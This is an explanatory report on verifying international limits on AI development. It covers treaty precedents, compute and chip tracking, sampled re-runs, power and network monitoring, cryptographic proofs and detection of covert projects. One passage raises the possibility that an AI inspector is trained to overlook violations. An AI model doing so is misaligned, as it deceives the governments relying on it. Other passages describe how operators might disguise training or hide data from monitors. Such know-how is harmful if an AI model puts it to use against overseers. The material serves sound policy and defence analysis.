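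Doubt about detection had a sound technical basis. The fermenters that grow bacteria for vaccines can also grow anthrax. A country doesn't need a large stockpile, because a small culture can multiply in days. Workers can also sterilise the equipment before inspectors arrive. UN inspectors in Iraq had far greater powers than the protocol would have given its inspectors, and they still took four years to get Iraq to admit it had made biological weapons. They succeeded partly by comparing imports with uses, as in the flame retardant example. Iraq had bought many tonnes of food for bacteria and couldn't explain where it had gone.

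These explanations reinforce one another. A government might risk exposing its biodefence and trade secrets for inspections that would probably catch a cheat, but it has much less reason to if it expects them to miss a well-run weapons programme. The Bush administration was also sceptical of arms control in general, so a better draft might have failed too.

As of late 2026, the treaty still has no inspectorate. Its members set up a working group in 2022 to strengthen it, including on verification. Malcolm Dando and Simon Whitby, writing in CBW Magazine (2025), think this is unlikely to succeed soon, and argue that members should use any later opportunity to set up declarations, visits and inspections like those of the chemical treaty. President Trump told the United Nations in September 2025 that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the ban, with an AI verification system. The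 next review conference is due by 2027.

### Is AI more like chemistry or biology?

AI hardware is more like chemistry, because advanced chips come from a few manufacturers and inspectors can count them. Scher and Thiergart (2024) write in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that inspectors could start counting immediately, and could install cameras to make sure no chips leave. Their proposal for checking how a data centre uses its chips resembles the phosphorus calculation. The owner keeps a register of the chips' work, the inspectors confirm parts of it, and the owner then shows that too few chip-hours remain unexplained for a forbidden training run.

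AI software is more like biology. Model weights are easy to copy, like a drug company's best microbe, and improved algorithms leave no stockpile to measure. A permitted training run may look much like a forbidden one from outside, as a vaccine plant can look like a weapons plant. Scher and Thiergart expect it would be hard to tell what chips are doing from their power consumption alone if a government were trying to disguise it.

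An agreement to limit large training runs would therefore be more like the chemical treaty, while a ban on certain research would face the problems of the biological one. The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would do both. It also lists challenge inspections as one way to find hidden chips. Experience with the chemical treaty suggests that governments might never request them, so it would be safer to choose some sites at random, so that no one has to make an accusation.

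Inspectors of AI data centres might have fewer large sites to cover than the OPCW does, and could stay at them permanently. But Scher and Thiergart warn that a government could split a forbidden run among many data centres with perhaps 5,000 chips each, so inspectors might have to watch fairly small ones too. They also say physical access can often substitute for technical checking tools that aren't ready yet. An early agreement that relied on such access would expose more trade secrets than a later one, and far more than a chemical inspector sees in a day.

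AI companies also have a stronger reason to resist. The treaty required chemical companies to prove that they weren't making nerve gas, which they had no wish to make. A limit on superintelligence would restrict the product that some AI companies exist to build, and even perfect protection for their trade secrets wouldn't remove that objection.

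## Can compliance be checked without seeing the secrets?

Chemical inspectors can walk through a factory and read its purchase records without learning its most valuable methods. An inspector with the same freedom in an AI data centre might leave with a copy of the model weights. Researchers are therefore trying to automate the checks, so that inspectors receive only a verdict while the weights, code and data stay hidden. Several methods for doing this worked in tests in 2025 and 2026, but only on single chips or on models far smaller than the leading ones. None is ready for a frontier data centre owned by a government determined to cheat.

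Baker and colleagues break the problem into four questions: whether the declared work happened as described, whether it followed the rules, whether the declared data centres also did any other large job, and whether anyone has a large undeclared data centre. A cheat will exploit whichever question the inspectors answer worst, so the system is only about as good as its weakest check. Undeclared data centres are a separate problem, because no device can check a computer that the inspectors don't know about.

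### Six layers of checking

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers, each of which could in principle answer all four questions:

| Layer | How it works | What the checker learns | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips keep signed records of the programs, models and data they use | Ideally, only whether the records comply | Commercial chips have some of the features, but a state could probably defeat them |
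| Network taps | Devices on the cables log samples of the data passing between machines | Fingerprints of the data, or the result of an automated comparison | Mostly designs; the strongest versions need new hardware beside the chips |
| Analogue sensors | Meters record power use, and a sealed computer re-runs samples of the declared work | Electrical patterns and yes-or-no results | Small-scale tests |
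| Whistleblower programmes | Employees report violations in confidence | What employees report, within an agreed scope | Could start now |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Answers to agreed questions, and anything staff let slip | Could start now |
| National intelligence | Agencies use spies, intercepted signals and hacking | Whatever they can get, including unrelated secrets | Already in use |

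The three layers that rely on people need no new technology, but nobody knows how well they would work. They depend on large groups being hard to keep quiet. OpenAI credited 287 people with contributing to GPT-4, not counting Microsoft's staff, and Google credited 1,254 with contributing to Gemini. But a government could confine a violation to a much smaller group that it had vetted and was watching, and AI that does engineers' work would shrink the group further. Baker and colleagues suggest letting employees see some of what their employer has declared and meet inspectors regularly in person. An employee could then say whether a declaration was false without explaining how the model worked.

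Scher and Thiergart organise their catalogue by what a government might want to know: where the AI chips are, whether a known data centre is running a large training job, and whether the model a company submits for testing is the one it uses. They rely more on physical access than Baker and colleagues do, and accept some cruder tools. They judge most of the methods they list to need years of research before anyone could use them.

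### Re-running a random sample

One way to check a declared job is to repeat part of it. Suppose a developer has declared a permitted training run. As the model trains, the developer saves its complete state at regular intervals, including the weights, the position in the training data and the state of the random-number generator, because the next step depends on all of them. The developer also records the code and data used between each saved state and the next.

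The developer keeps these records but publishes a cryptographic hash of each one. A hash is a short string of characters computed from a file. Any change to the file gives a different hash, and a rival has no practical way to reconstruct the file from a well-designed hash. Publishing the hashes commits the developer to one account of the training without revealing it.

The verifier chooses which segments to check only after the developer has committed. If the developer knew the choice beforehand, it could carry out those segments honestly and invent the rest. Neither side should control the choice, so each can lock in a secret random number before they reveal both and combine them to make the selection. *SciCheck* (2026), a system for checking researchers' claims about their training runs, instead takes its random numbers from a public ledger entry that doesn't exist until after the researcher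 has committed.

The developer then loads the chosen records into a sealed computer that both sides trust. The computer checks that the records match the published hashes, reruns the segment from the first saved state, and compares the result with the next saved state. It outputs only "match" or "no match".

If a share f of the segments is false, n random checks catch at least one with probability 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. With 1% of segments false and 300 checks, this is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. The length of the run makes almost no difference. If the log has 100,000 segments, the sealed computer repeats only 0.3% of the work. As with New START's missile inspections, smaller amounts of cheating are much harder to catch:

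| Share of segments that are false | Chance that 300 checks catch one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | About 300 |
| 0.1% | 26% | About 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 3% | About 30,000 |

In a data centre with 100,000 chips, 1% of the work equals 1,000 chips running full time. If each chip managed 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, which is realistic for an H100, those 1,000 chips would take about a month to reach 10²⁴ operations, the ceiling in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty. Over ten months, a cheat would need to divert only 0.1% of the work, so a verifier of that treaty should plan for thousands of checks.

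This method reveals very little. A "match" or "no match" carries one bit, so 300 answers carry at most 300 bits, even if someone has secretly programmed the sealed computer to leak data through them. The weights of a trillion-parameter model, at 16 bits each, take up 16 trillion bits. If the seal holds, the inspection comes close to the ideal case in Coe and Vaynman's theory, in which inspectors learn only whether the host is complying and a deal is always possible.

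The seal is the difficult part. Baker and colleagues propose a small computing cluster inside two rings of security. The verifier supplies and guards the chips, so it can trust the results. The host guards the room around them, searches people as they leave, blocks radio signals and limits how much information goes out. Scher and Thiergart call such mutually trusted computing "a tall order", and Baker and colleagues list building the cluster among the remaining tasks.

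Re-running training works on small jobs. In *ReplayAudit*, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) built a version for fine-tuning, in which a company adapts an existing model with a little more training. Their prototype caught a false record during a random audit of a model with 7 billion parameters. In separate tests, they repeated 2,100 training steps on models of 7 to 14 billion parameters and got results identical to the last bit.

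*ReplayAudit* also tested whether audits would take less time if they checked suspicious steps more often, such as those with sudden jumps in the model's error. When the invented cheat changed how fast the model learned, this cut the time for a full audit by 49% in one setting and 67% in another. When the cheat skipped steps, which left few signs, the audit took 38% longer than one that chose steps purely at random. The audit is not confidential, because the auditor can read the model and the data. Hiding them would require running the same procedure inside a sealed computer.

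Record-keeping also slows training. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, tested a signed log with compact fingerprints of the weights and occasional re-runs. With a model of about 2 billion parameters, training took up to 19% longer and used up to 11% more memory. If cost rose in proportion to time, the log would add up to $190 million to a $1 billion run. Liu and Sharma designed the system to help scientists trust one another's results. Their faster version assumes that the trainer can't forge the output of a disguised program running on its own machines, which is a strong assumption when the trainer is a government.

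### When an honest result doesn't match

Honest re-runs can give slightly different results, because computers round numbers and the order of operations affects the rounding. In ordinary computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes out as 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. AI chips add many values in parallel, in an order that may vary from run to run.

*IMMACULATE* (2026) treats exact reproduction as infeasible for large language models and accepts results within a set numerical tolerance. *DiFR* (2025) also allows for small numerical differences when it re-runs a model's answers, and still detects subtle changes in how a provider runs the model. But a tolerance leaves a little room for cheating, so exact matches are better where possible.

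*ReplayAudit* got exact matches by controlling how the chips did the arithmetic. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, note that the Chinese company DeepSeek has released software that makes the results of one of its leading models reproducible, reportedly with little loss of speed. Exact reproduction therefore looks more like an engineering problem than a fundamental barrier, at least if the verifier has the same type of chip as the developer. Needing the same chip complicates a treaty, because a company in the rival country may make it.

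### Watching from outside the chips

A log can be accurate and still leave out a forbidden job. To rule this out, inspectors need an independent measure of how much work the chips did. If the declared jobs would have kept the chips busy only 80% of the time, but the chips drew full power throughout, the owner would need to explain the difference.

Electrical measurements can help show whether a chip is being used for training. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) measured the current flowing into an H200, a newer Nvidia chip than the H100. Kimpson (2026) reports in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* that Gargiulo and Kulp's software distinguished training from other work with 97% accuracy on families of models it had never encountered. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) made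 the same distinction using readings that the chips already produce. Accuracy fell when the operator disguised the training in ways the software hadn't learned to recognise, and in one test the detection rate dropped to 43%.

Kimpson instead trained a detector only on permitted work and had it raise an alarm at anything else, so nobody had to predict how an operator might cheat. In the test, one H200 answered prompts for a day, with 188 short bursts of training mixed in. The detector caught every burst, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. This result is encouraging, given Scher and Thiergart's doubts about power readings. But Kimpson tested only one chip and a very small model, and the simulated operator didn't change its tactics to evade the detector.

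At a rate of one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours, a facility with 100,000 chips would have more than 11,000 an hour. Inspectors could ignore isolated alarms and respond only when thousands of chips departed from the permitted pattern together, as they would in a large training run, but Kimpson's experiment used one chip and couldn't test this. The detector also depends on a recording that contains only permitted work. If the operator secretly trains a model while inspectors make that recording, the detector may later miss training without any sign that it has failed. Detailed electrical readings could also expose secrets, since researchers have used a chip's magnetic field to work out the structure of the AI model running on it. Both sides would need to vet the sensors and limit the data they send out.

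Network taps measure the flow of data instead. Cankaya and colleagues designed one for the point where a data centre connects to the outside world. It would hash all the data passing through and send the verifier only the hashes. The verifier could later pick hashes at random, and the owner would have to produce the original data for a sealed computer to examine. If the owner had misreported 0.1% of the records, 3,200 random challenges would have a 96% chance of exposing the misreporting.

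Neither side would have to trust a processor supplied by the other. The hashes would travel as light through a fibre-optic cable, and a passive splitter would give the owner a copy of the signal the verifier receives. The owner could confirm that only the correct hashes were leaving the building. Cankaya and colleagues think a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months, with parts that cost less than the team's time, but they haven't yet tested the design on hardware. The tap monitors only what leaves the data centre, not what the chips compute inside, and an owner could still hide some information in the AI's ordinary answers.

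Scher and Thiergart favour a cruder method, which is to cap how fast data can move between groups of chips. In a large training run, many chips constantly exchange updates to the model's weights, while chips answering users' questions send out only text. Suppose a group of 128 chips each produce 2,000 tokens (fragments of words) a second, and each token takes 200 bytes to send. The group needs a connection of about 51 megabytes a second. A single update to a model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, is 2 terabytes and would take about 11 hours to send over that connection. Training takes many thousands of updates, so a run spread over many such groups would be impractically slow.

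Inspectors could enforce this cap without access to any code, data or weights. They would need to visit the data centre and check that nobody had added cables. Scher and Thiergart think minor changes to existing equipment would probably be enough. The cap would weaken as developers found ways to train with smaller or less frequent updates, and it wouldn't stop training that fits within one group of chips.

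### Security features inside the chips

Security features in AI chips could give the most precise information, because they have direct access to the code and data. Secure boot lets a chip start only if its system software is an approved version. Confidential computing keeps a job's code and data encrypted except inside a protected part of the chip, so even the machine's owner can't read them. The chip then signs a statement that identifies the program it ran.

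This arrangement suits tests in which both sides have secrets. Without revealing its questions, a government might want to test whether a company's model can help design a biological weapon, while the company doesn't want to hand over the model's weights. Each could encrypt its secrets and send them to a chip that would run only a program both had inspected. The UK's AI Security Institute used confidential computing in a pilot of private safety tests with Anthropic and OpenMined, an organisation that develops privacy software.

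*Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (2026) describes a working prototype for parties that distrust each other. They first agree on a list of the programs and data each will supply, and the system locks the list. Before submitting its material, each party checks a report signed by the processor to confirm that the machine is genuine and the list hasn't changed.

Confidential computing mainly protects a customer's data from a cloud company. A treaty would demand much more of it, because the suspected cheat might be a government with the chip in its own building and plenty of time to take it apart. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, Nvidia excludes "sophisticated physical attacks" from the threats that the H100's confidential computing protects against. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in comparable security technologies from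 Intel and AMD. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that the H100 generation's protection also didn't extend to jobs that used several AI chips together. It could therefore cover a test of a modest model but not a frontier training run.

Some of these weaknesses matter less if inspectors can visit. Tamper-evident casings and seals show marks if the owner interferes with a chip, and inspectors can find those marks by examining a random sample. Tamper-proof hardware is more ambitious because it has to prevent interference rather than just reveal it, for example by destroying the chip if someone opens the casing. It could also work without visits. A tamper-proof chip might block any job that broke the rules, or slow down unless it regularly received a new licence.

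A licence system would give whoever issues the licences control over the chips, as well as a way to check them. If Washington issued the licences for chips in China, it could shut down Chinese AI in a dispute, so China would be unlikely to accept the system. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown. Alternatively, each country could license its own chips, and the other could monitor those licences but not block them.

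Existing chips are a further obstacle, because owners can't repair hardware flaws after manufacture. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million chips at $30,000 each would cost about $120 billion, and Nvidia shipped almost that many data-centre chips in 2023 alone. Attaching a separate secure processor to each existing chip may be cheaper. Scher and Thiergart estimate that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years.

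### Proofs that reveal nothing else

Sealed computers and secure chips both require trust in hardware. A zero-knowledge proof, the idea physicists adapted for checking warheads, relies on mathematics instead. The developer would attach a proof to its result, and anyone could check the proof without access to the weights or data.

*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains how such proofs work for neural networks. The developer first publishes a fingerprint of the weights, so that it can't change them later. It then expresses the whole computation as equations. Most of the work in a neural network is multiplying and adding, so the main claims have the form "this enormous sum equals this number". A method called sumcheck lets a verifier test such a claim without doing the sum. In each round, the verifier sends a random number and the developer replies with a short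 formula. Each round halves the remaining problem, so a sum of about a billion terms takes 30 rounds. A developer that started with a false total would almost certainly fail to keep its replies consistent, because it couldn't predict the random numbers. Further steps hide the private values.

The verifier can check a finished proof in milliseconds or seconds, but producing one takes a great deal of computing. Xia and colleagues report that a system called zkLLM needs nearly 15 minutes to prove that a model with 13 billion parameters processed a single long prompt correctly. Proving one step of fine-tuning for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters takes two to four minutes, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. At that ratio, proving every step of a frontier training run would take about 1,000 times as much computing as the run itself.

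Sampling could make proofs more practical. If a run had a million steps and the developer had to prove 300 that the verifier picked at random, the proofs would add about 30% to the run's computation, assuming that proving a step still took 1,000 times as much computation as running it. That is a lot of extra computation, but neither side would need to trust a sealed computer. Memory is another constraint. Proving one fine-tuning step for a model with 7 billion parameters takes about 2.9 terabytes of memory in total, which fits on one chip only because the software handles the model one layer at a time.

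The time needed to prove inference, which means running a finished model, is falling quickly. *Sable* (2026) proves the output of a 32-billion-parameter model in 1/64 to 1/40 of zkLLM's time per parameter and token. Some of that gain comes from a faster chip, and *Sable* doesn't yet hide the weights. Xia and colleagues list a system from the company Attestable that handles 53 tokens a second with a 31-billion-parameter model on one H100, while zkLLM handles two to three with its smaller model on an older chip. These systems prove somewhat different things, so the speeds aren't directly comparable. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues avoid most of the proving work by having the provider commit to a full record of the computation and reveal only a few randomly chosen parts, which gives statistical evidence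 instead of a complete proof.

Methods for verifying training are further behind, although a developer can quickly prove some facts about a trained model. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) presents a method for proving how well a trained model performs on inputs that an auditor has chosen. For models of up to 13 billion parameters, generating the proof took between 16 and 131 seconds, and checking it took less than half a second. The proof doesn't show how the developer trained the model, so it could support a rule about what models may do but not a limit on how much computing is used to train them.

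### Telling a forbidden job from a permitted one

Proving that a training log is accurate doesn't establish that the training was allowed. Some rules, such as a cap on computation, are easy to check from the log. Training a typical language model takes roughly six operations for each parameter and each token of training data. A model with 70 billion parameters trained on 2 trillion tokens takes about 8.4 × 10²³ operations, just under the draft treaty's ceiling of 10²⁴. A sealed computer could take both numbers from the log and report only that the total is below the limit.

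A ban on dangerous research is much harder to turn into a calculation. Scher and Thiergart used a limit on training operations as their example partly because the science of judging whether an AI system is safe is still undeveloped. Baker and colleagues warn that a rule about a model's size or test scores may not capture the danger that worries governments.

Human experts could examine the code and use their judgement, but they would remember what they had read. An AI inspector might avoid this problem. It could study the code and data inside a sealed computer, answer an agreed question, and then have its memory wiped. IFP, an American think tank, listed this among the main verification technologies in August 2026. Both governments would have to trust the same AI system, including that nobody had trained it to overlook certain violations, even though they had made the agreement partly because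 they didn't trust AI.

### How long, and how much?

In the same August 2026 report, IFP judged that no AI verification technology was mature and that most of the promising ones had no working prototype. Even by optimistic counts, barely 50 people worldwide were working on them. Baker and colleagues had found the field similarly neglected the year before. Funders gave $4.1 million in 2024 for research on secure processors attached to AI chips, and in 2025 they announced another $2 million to $10 million for hardware-based methods.

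These sums are small for an industry in which one rack of AI servers can cost more than $3 million. IFP estimates that an ideal cluster for developing prototypes would cost tens of millions of dollars. It also cites estimates by the research organisation RAND that a data centre secure enough to protect model weights from the most capable attackers would cost $37 million to $50 million as a proof of concept and $277 million to $345 million at full scale. Those figures don't include a verification system, but they give an idea of what a sealed computer might cost. Installation would be a larger job, because precise measurements might require a sensor for every chip, or millions of devices. One sensor per rack would be enough if governments accepted a wider margin of error.

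Money can't remove all the delay. Baker and colleagues recommend building prototypes, having expert attackers try to defeat them, and only then mass-producing them. IFP proposes a contest in which teams run real AI jobs on small clusters under mock agreements, with prizes for cheating undetected and for catching cheats. So far, researchers have mostly tested their methods against cheating they devised themselves, a much weaker test than an intelligence agency would provide.

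Methods that depend on samples and sensors can miss small computing jobs, which will become more dangerous as algorithms improve. Baker and colleagues therefore expect sensors and taps to be most useful in the early years of an agreement. Later, governments would need more precise methods, such as secure features built into new chips, or better defences against whatever a small hidden job could produce.

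If governments wanted an agreement before the technology was ready, IFP expects they would have to rely on large-scale inspections or on shutting down data centres. A complete shutdown is the easiest rule to check without exposing secrets, because a meter on the power line can show that the chips are off. It is also the most burdensome rule to obey, because it stops permitted work as well as forbidden work.

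## Could a country hide a superintelligence project?

A government could sign an agreement, open its declared data centres to inspection and continue the work secretly somewhere else. It would struggle to hide a project as large as today's leading ones for long, but it might hide a smaller one for years. The danger depends on what a small project could achieve in that time.

### The traces a large project leaves

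Chips leave the most useful trace because few companies can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, point out that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all the most advanced processors, and three companies supply the fast memory those processors need. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Governments with access to these companies could follow each new chip from the factory to a data centre.

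Chips are harder to track once they leave the factory, as American export controls have shown. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought chips with the computing power of about 660,000 H100s into China, with a likely range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Court cases and press investigations point to the equivalent of nearly 300,000, so public sources probably miss more than half of the smuggling. C4ADS (2026), a group that investigates illicit trade, searched procurement and trade records and found 56 restricted chips at Chinese universities and research institutions, plus 50 diverted shipments worth about $13.4 million. At $30,000 a chip, those shipments would amount to roughly 450 chips, a tiny fraction of Epoch AI's estimate.

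Koopmanschap and Barten report that investigators have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner. They think further work could trace much of the remainder, leaving about a million unaccounted for. Knowing who owns a chip doesn't always reveal where it is. But Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, partly because developers are learning to spread training across many sites.

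Large data centres are hard to hide because they use so much electricity and need so much cooling. One with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts continuously and must shed the same amount of heat. Any country with good satellites can photograph the cooling equipment without the host's permission. In one test that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, an image classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all the smaller ones, whose cooling equipment looks much like that of ordinary commercial buildings. This was a single study using public images, and intelligence agencies may do better.

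Electricity companies can see how much power a site uses, but outsiders need their cooperation to get the records. Smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also use large amounts of power around the clock, so the records are more useful for checking a suspected site than for finding an unknown one.

Construction is easy to watch from space, and it also produces permits, contracts and company announcements. Continuations' *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* argues that gigawatt data centres are easier to find than uranium enrichment plants. That is probably right for a gigawatt site, which could power about a million H100s, but a covert project might be much smaller. Satellite images also reveal a building's existence more reliably than its purpose.

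Staff movements are visible to colleagues, recruiters and anyone who reads the research literature. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the most capable AI, so people might notice if a group of them vanished from public view. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov saw that American and British physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, concluded that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin. Such disappearances are a weaker clue in AI, because companies already publish little and researchers often change jobs. The clue will weaken further as AI systems do more of the research.

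Intercepted communications can provide the most specific evidence, such as an order that names the project. But only intelligence agencies are likely to have this evidence, and they may be unable to share it without revealing how they got it. Outsiders can't tell how often interception works, and Koopmanschap and Barten don't estimate how small a project it could detect.

### What weak evidence adds up to

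Several unreliable sources can together make detection likely. Suppose five sources each have an independent 20% chance per year of exposing a covert project. The chance that all five miss it for a year is 0.8⁵, or 33%, so the chance of detection is 67%. Over two years, the chance of detection rises to 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%.

The sources may not be independent. If all five depend on the same informant, the chance of detection is only 20% in one year and 36% in two. More realistically, good security weakens many sources at once. Suppose half of all covert projects have excellent security, which gives each source a 5% chance of detecting them, and the other half have poor security, which gives each a 35% chance. The average chance per source is still 20%, but the overall chance of detection falls to 56% in one year and 69% in two. A project with excellent security has a 60% chance of staying hidden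 for both years.

A government could also wrongly conclude that its rival is hiding a project. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) assumes a 5% chance each year of a covert attempt to build nuclear weapons. Suppose a government also sees a 5% chance that its rival is hiding an AI project, then receives evidence that is ten times as likely to appear if the rival is cheating. Among 2,000 such rivals, 100 would be cheating and 1,900 would be honest. If the evidence appeared for 50% of the cheating rivals and 5% of the honest ones, there would be 50 true alarms and 95 false ones, so an alarm would have about a 34% chance of being true.

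A government that bombed a data centre on that evidence would be wrong about two times in three. Asking for an inspection would be better, because a second, independent piece of evidence of the same strength would raise the probability to 84%. A second report from the same informant would add almost nothing. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American claims about mobile germ laboratories relied largely on one defector, code-named Curveball, whose story was false.

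Governments must make a political judgement about how much doubt to tolerate, because no calculation can settle it. An article in War on the Rocks makes this point about the 1963 nuclear test-ban talks, in which the number of inspections each side would accept was a political judgement and did not come from seismologists.

### How long earlier programmes stayed hidden

Governments have hidden large weapons programmes for years, sometimes while inspectors were visiting. The dates below are approximate, and intelligence agencies may have known about some programmes before the public did.

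| Programme | Secret work began | What exposed it | Time hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet biological weapons, after the ban | 1973 | An anthrax leak in 1979, then a senior defector in 1989 | 6 years until serious suspicion, 16 until an insider's account |
| Iraq's nuclear weapons | Early 1980s | Inspections after the 1991 Gulf War | About 10 years |
| Iran's uranium enrichment | 1985 | An exile group's announcement in 2002 | About 17 years |
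| Iran's underground plant at Fordow | About 2006 | Western intelligence, made public in 2009 | About 3 years |
| Syria's nuclear reactor | About 2001 | Photographs from inside the building in 2007 | About 6 years |

The Soviet biological weapons programme shows how long a government can deny strong evidence. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and some American scientists found the explanation plausible. The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors to check it. The microbiologist Vladimir Pasechnik described the programme to British intelligence after defecting in 1989, and Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged it in 1992.

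Inspectors regularly checked declared nuclear material at Tuwaitha, Iraq's main nuclear research centre, while undeclared weapons work continued in other buildings there. Their access to declared activities gave them little information about undeclared ones.

Iran's record suggests that large projects are harder to hide than small ones. Its early centrifuge research, in small workshops, escaped public notice for about 17 years. Its first large enrichment plant, at Natanz, became public within about two years of construction starting. Syria's reactor is a partial exception, because analysts could see the building in satellite images but couldn't be sure of its purpose until they had pictures of the interior.

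These cases can't show how often concealment succeeds, because the table can't include undiscovered programmes. AI research may also be easier to hide than nuclear work. Scher notes that chips and data centres are the only inputs to AI research with a notable physical footprint, and that the research needs relatively few chips.

The Soviet programme also shows the risk of relying on whistleblowers. It employed tens of thousands of people at its peak. If it averaged only 10,000 over 16 years, one senior scientist defected in 160,000 person-years of work. At that rate, a project with 1,000 staff would have only about a 6% chance of losing someone like Pasechnik in ten years. But the Soviet rate may have been unusually low, because scientists couldn't easily leave the country, many didn't know the full purpose of their work, and nobody had offered them a safe way to report it.

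Scher proposes to change those conditions with anonymous reporting channels, rewards, and asylum for whistleblowers and their families. The rewards could be modelled on those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher also suggests interviews with researchers, and search warrants approved by an international judge the host country has accepted. These measures would probably work better in open societies, so American negotiators might worry that an American project would leak sooner than a Chinese one.

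### How large could a hidden project be?

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders can't rule out deliberately hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although hiding 100,000 would be difficult. They say investigators might fail to trace about a million chips, and they treat that number as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

The most detailed estimates accompany AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the scenario's team thinks that the two governments could find 98.5% of existing chips, and that a project using the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive strategic advantage. The team estimates that China could divert 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI compute in the year before a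 deal without leaving unambiguous evidence.

Even 1.5% of the 20.2 million chips that Koopmanschap and Barten count is about 300,000 chips, which is a lot of computing power. Epoch AI's central estimate for smuggling into China is more than twice as high, at roughly 3% of the world total if each chip counts as one H100. Smuggled chips might still be found, since many of them may sit in commercial data centres that a government would declare under an agreement. But the comparison suggests that finding 98.5% of chips would take a much greater effort than governments have made so far.

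In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, was confident that a covert project using smuggled chips would fall behind open projects. He argued that about 99% of AI compute is in large data centres that their owners could declare. This argument assumes that the open projects keep advancing, as they do in *AI 2040*. If an agreement stopped them, a slow covert project could eventually overtake them.

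### The MIRI draft

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a November 2025 draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would halt progress towards superintelligence, potentially for decades, but people could keep using existing AI models. The halt would last until the coalition no longer considered AI development catastrophically dangerous, which might require years of proven success in making AI systems safe.

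The draft combines limits on training with limits on chips:

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training with more than 10²⁴ operations | Banned |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Training with fewer than 10²² operations | Allowed without approval |
| Holding more than 16 H100-equivalents together | Allowed only in monitored facilities |

The draft's limits are strict enough to ban a repeat of the training run for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in early 2025, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. Two of the other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would set the ban at 10²⁷ operations, a thousand times the draft's limit.

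The limit on chips helps enforce the limit on training. At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second each, 16 H100s would need almost five years to reach 10²⁴ operations. A hidden site with 10,000 would need about three days, so the coalition would have to find existing chips as well as track new ones. The drafters don't think voluntary declarations would be enough, because each government would assume the other was hiding some chips. Intelligence agencies and police would therefore join the search.

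Someone might also link many small clusters over the internet. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* explains that the agreement uses a connection speed of 25 gigabits per second to help distinguish ordinary internet connections from those used to train AI. Almost no home or ordinary business connection is that fast, while AI developers typically train models over much faster links.

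The draft would also restrict research that could lead to superintelligence or make the agreement harder to verify. Governments would check compliance through intelligence gathering, interviews and whistleblowers. Inspectors would confirm that permitted training runs used only approved methods, because an unfamiliar algorithm would be evidence of forbidden research. If the coalition found a covert project, it could start with diplomacy and sanctions, then escalate to disrupting the project.

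The drafters think that large secret government AI facilities probably don't exist yet. If they are right, there would be less to find under an early agreement than under a later one.

### When the hardware becomes too small to see

The main objection to any agreement based on counting chips is that better algorithms keep reducing the number of chips needed. The MIRI draft cites an estimate that the computation required to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued, a project that needed 100,000 H100-equivalents today would shrink as follows:

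| Years from now | H100-equivalents needed | Could satellites alone identify the site? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | Probably, unless the owner is hiding it |
| 2 | 11,000 | Probably, unless the owner is hiding it |
| 4 | 1,200 | Probably not |
| 6 | 140 | No |

Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress.

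Governments could respond by lowering the limits, but to keep up with a threefold yearly improvement, the draft's limit of 16 H100s would have to fall below two within two years. After that, inspectors would need to monitor ordinary people's computers, which the drafters doubt is possible and consider morally undesirable.

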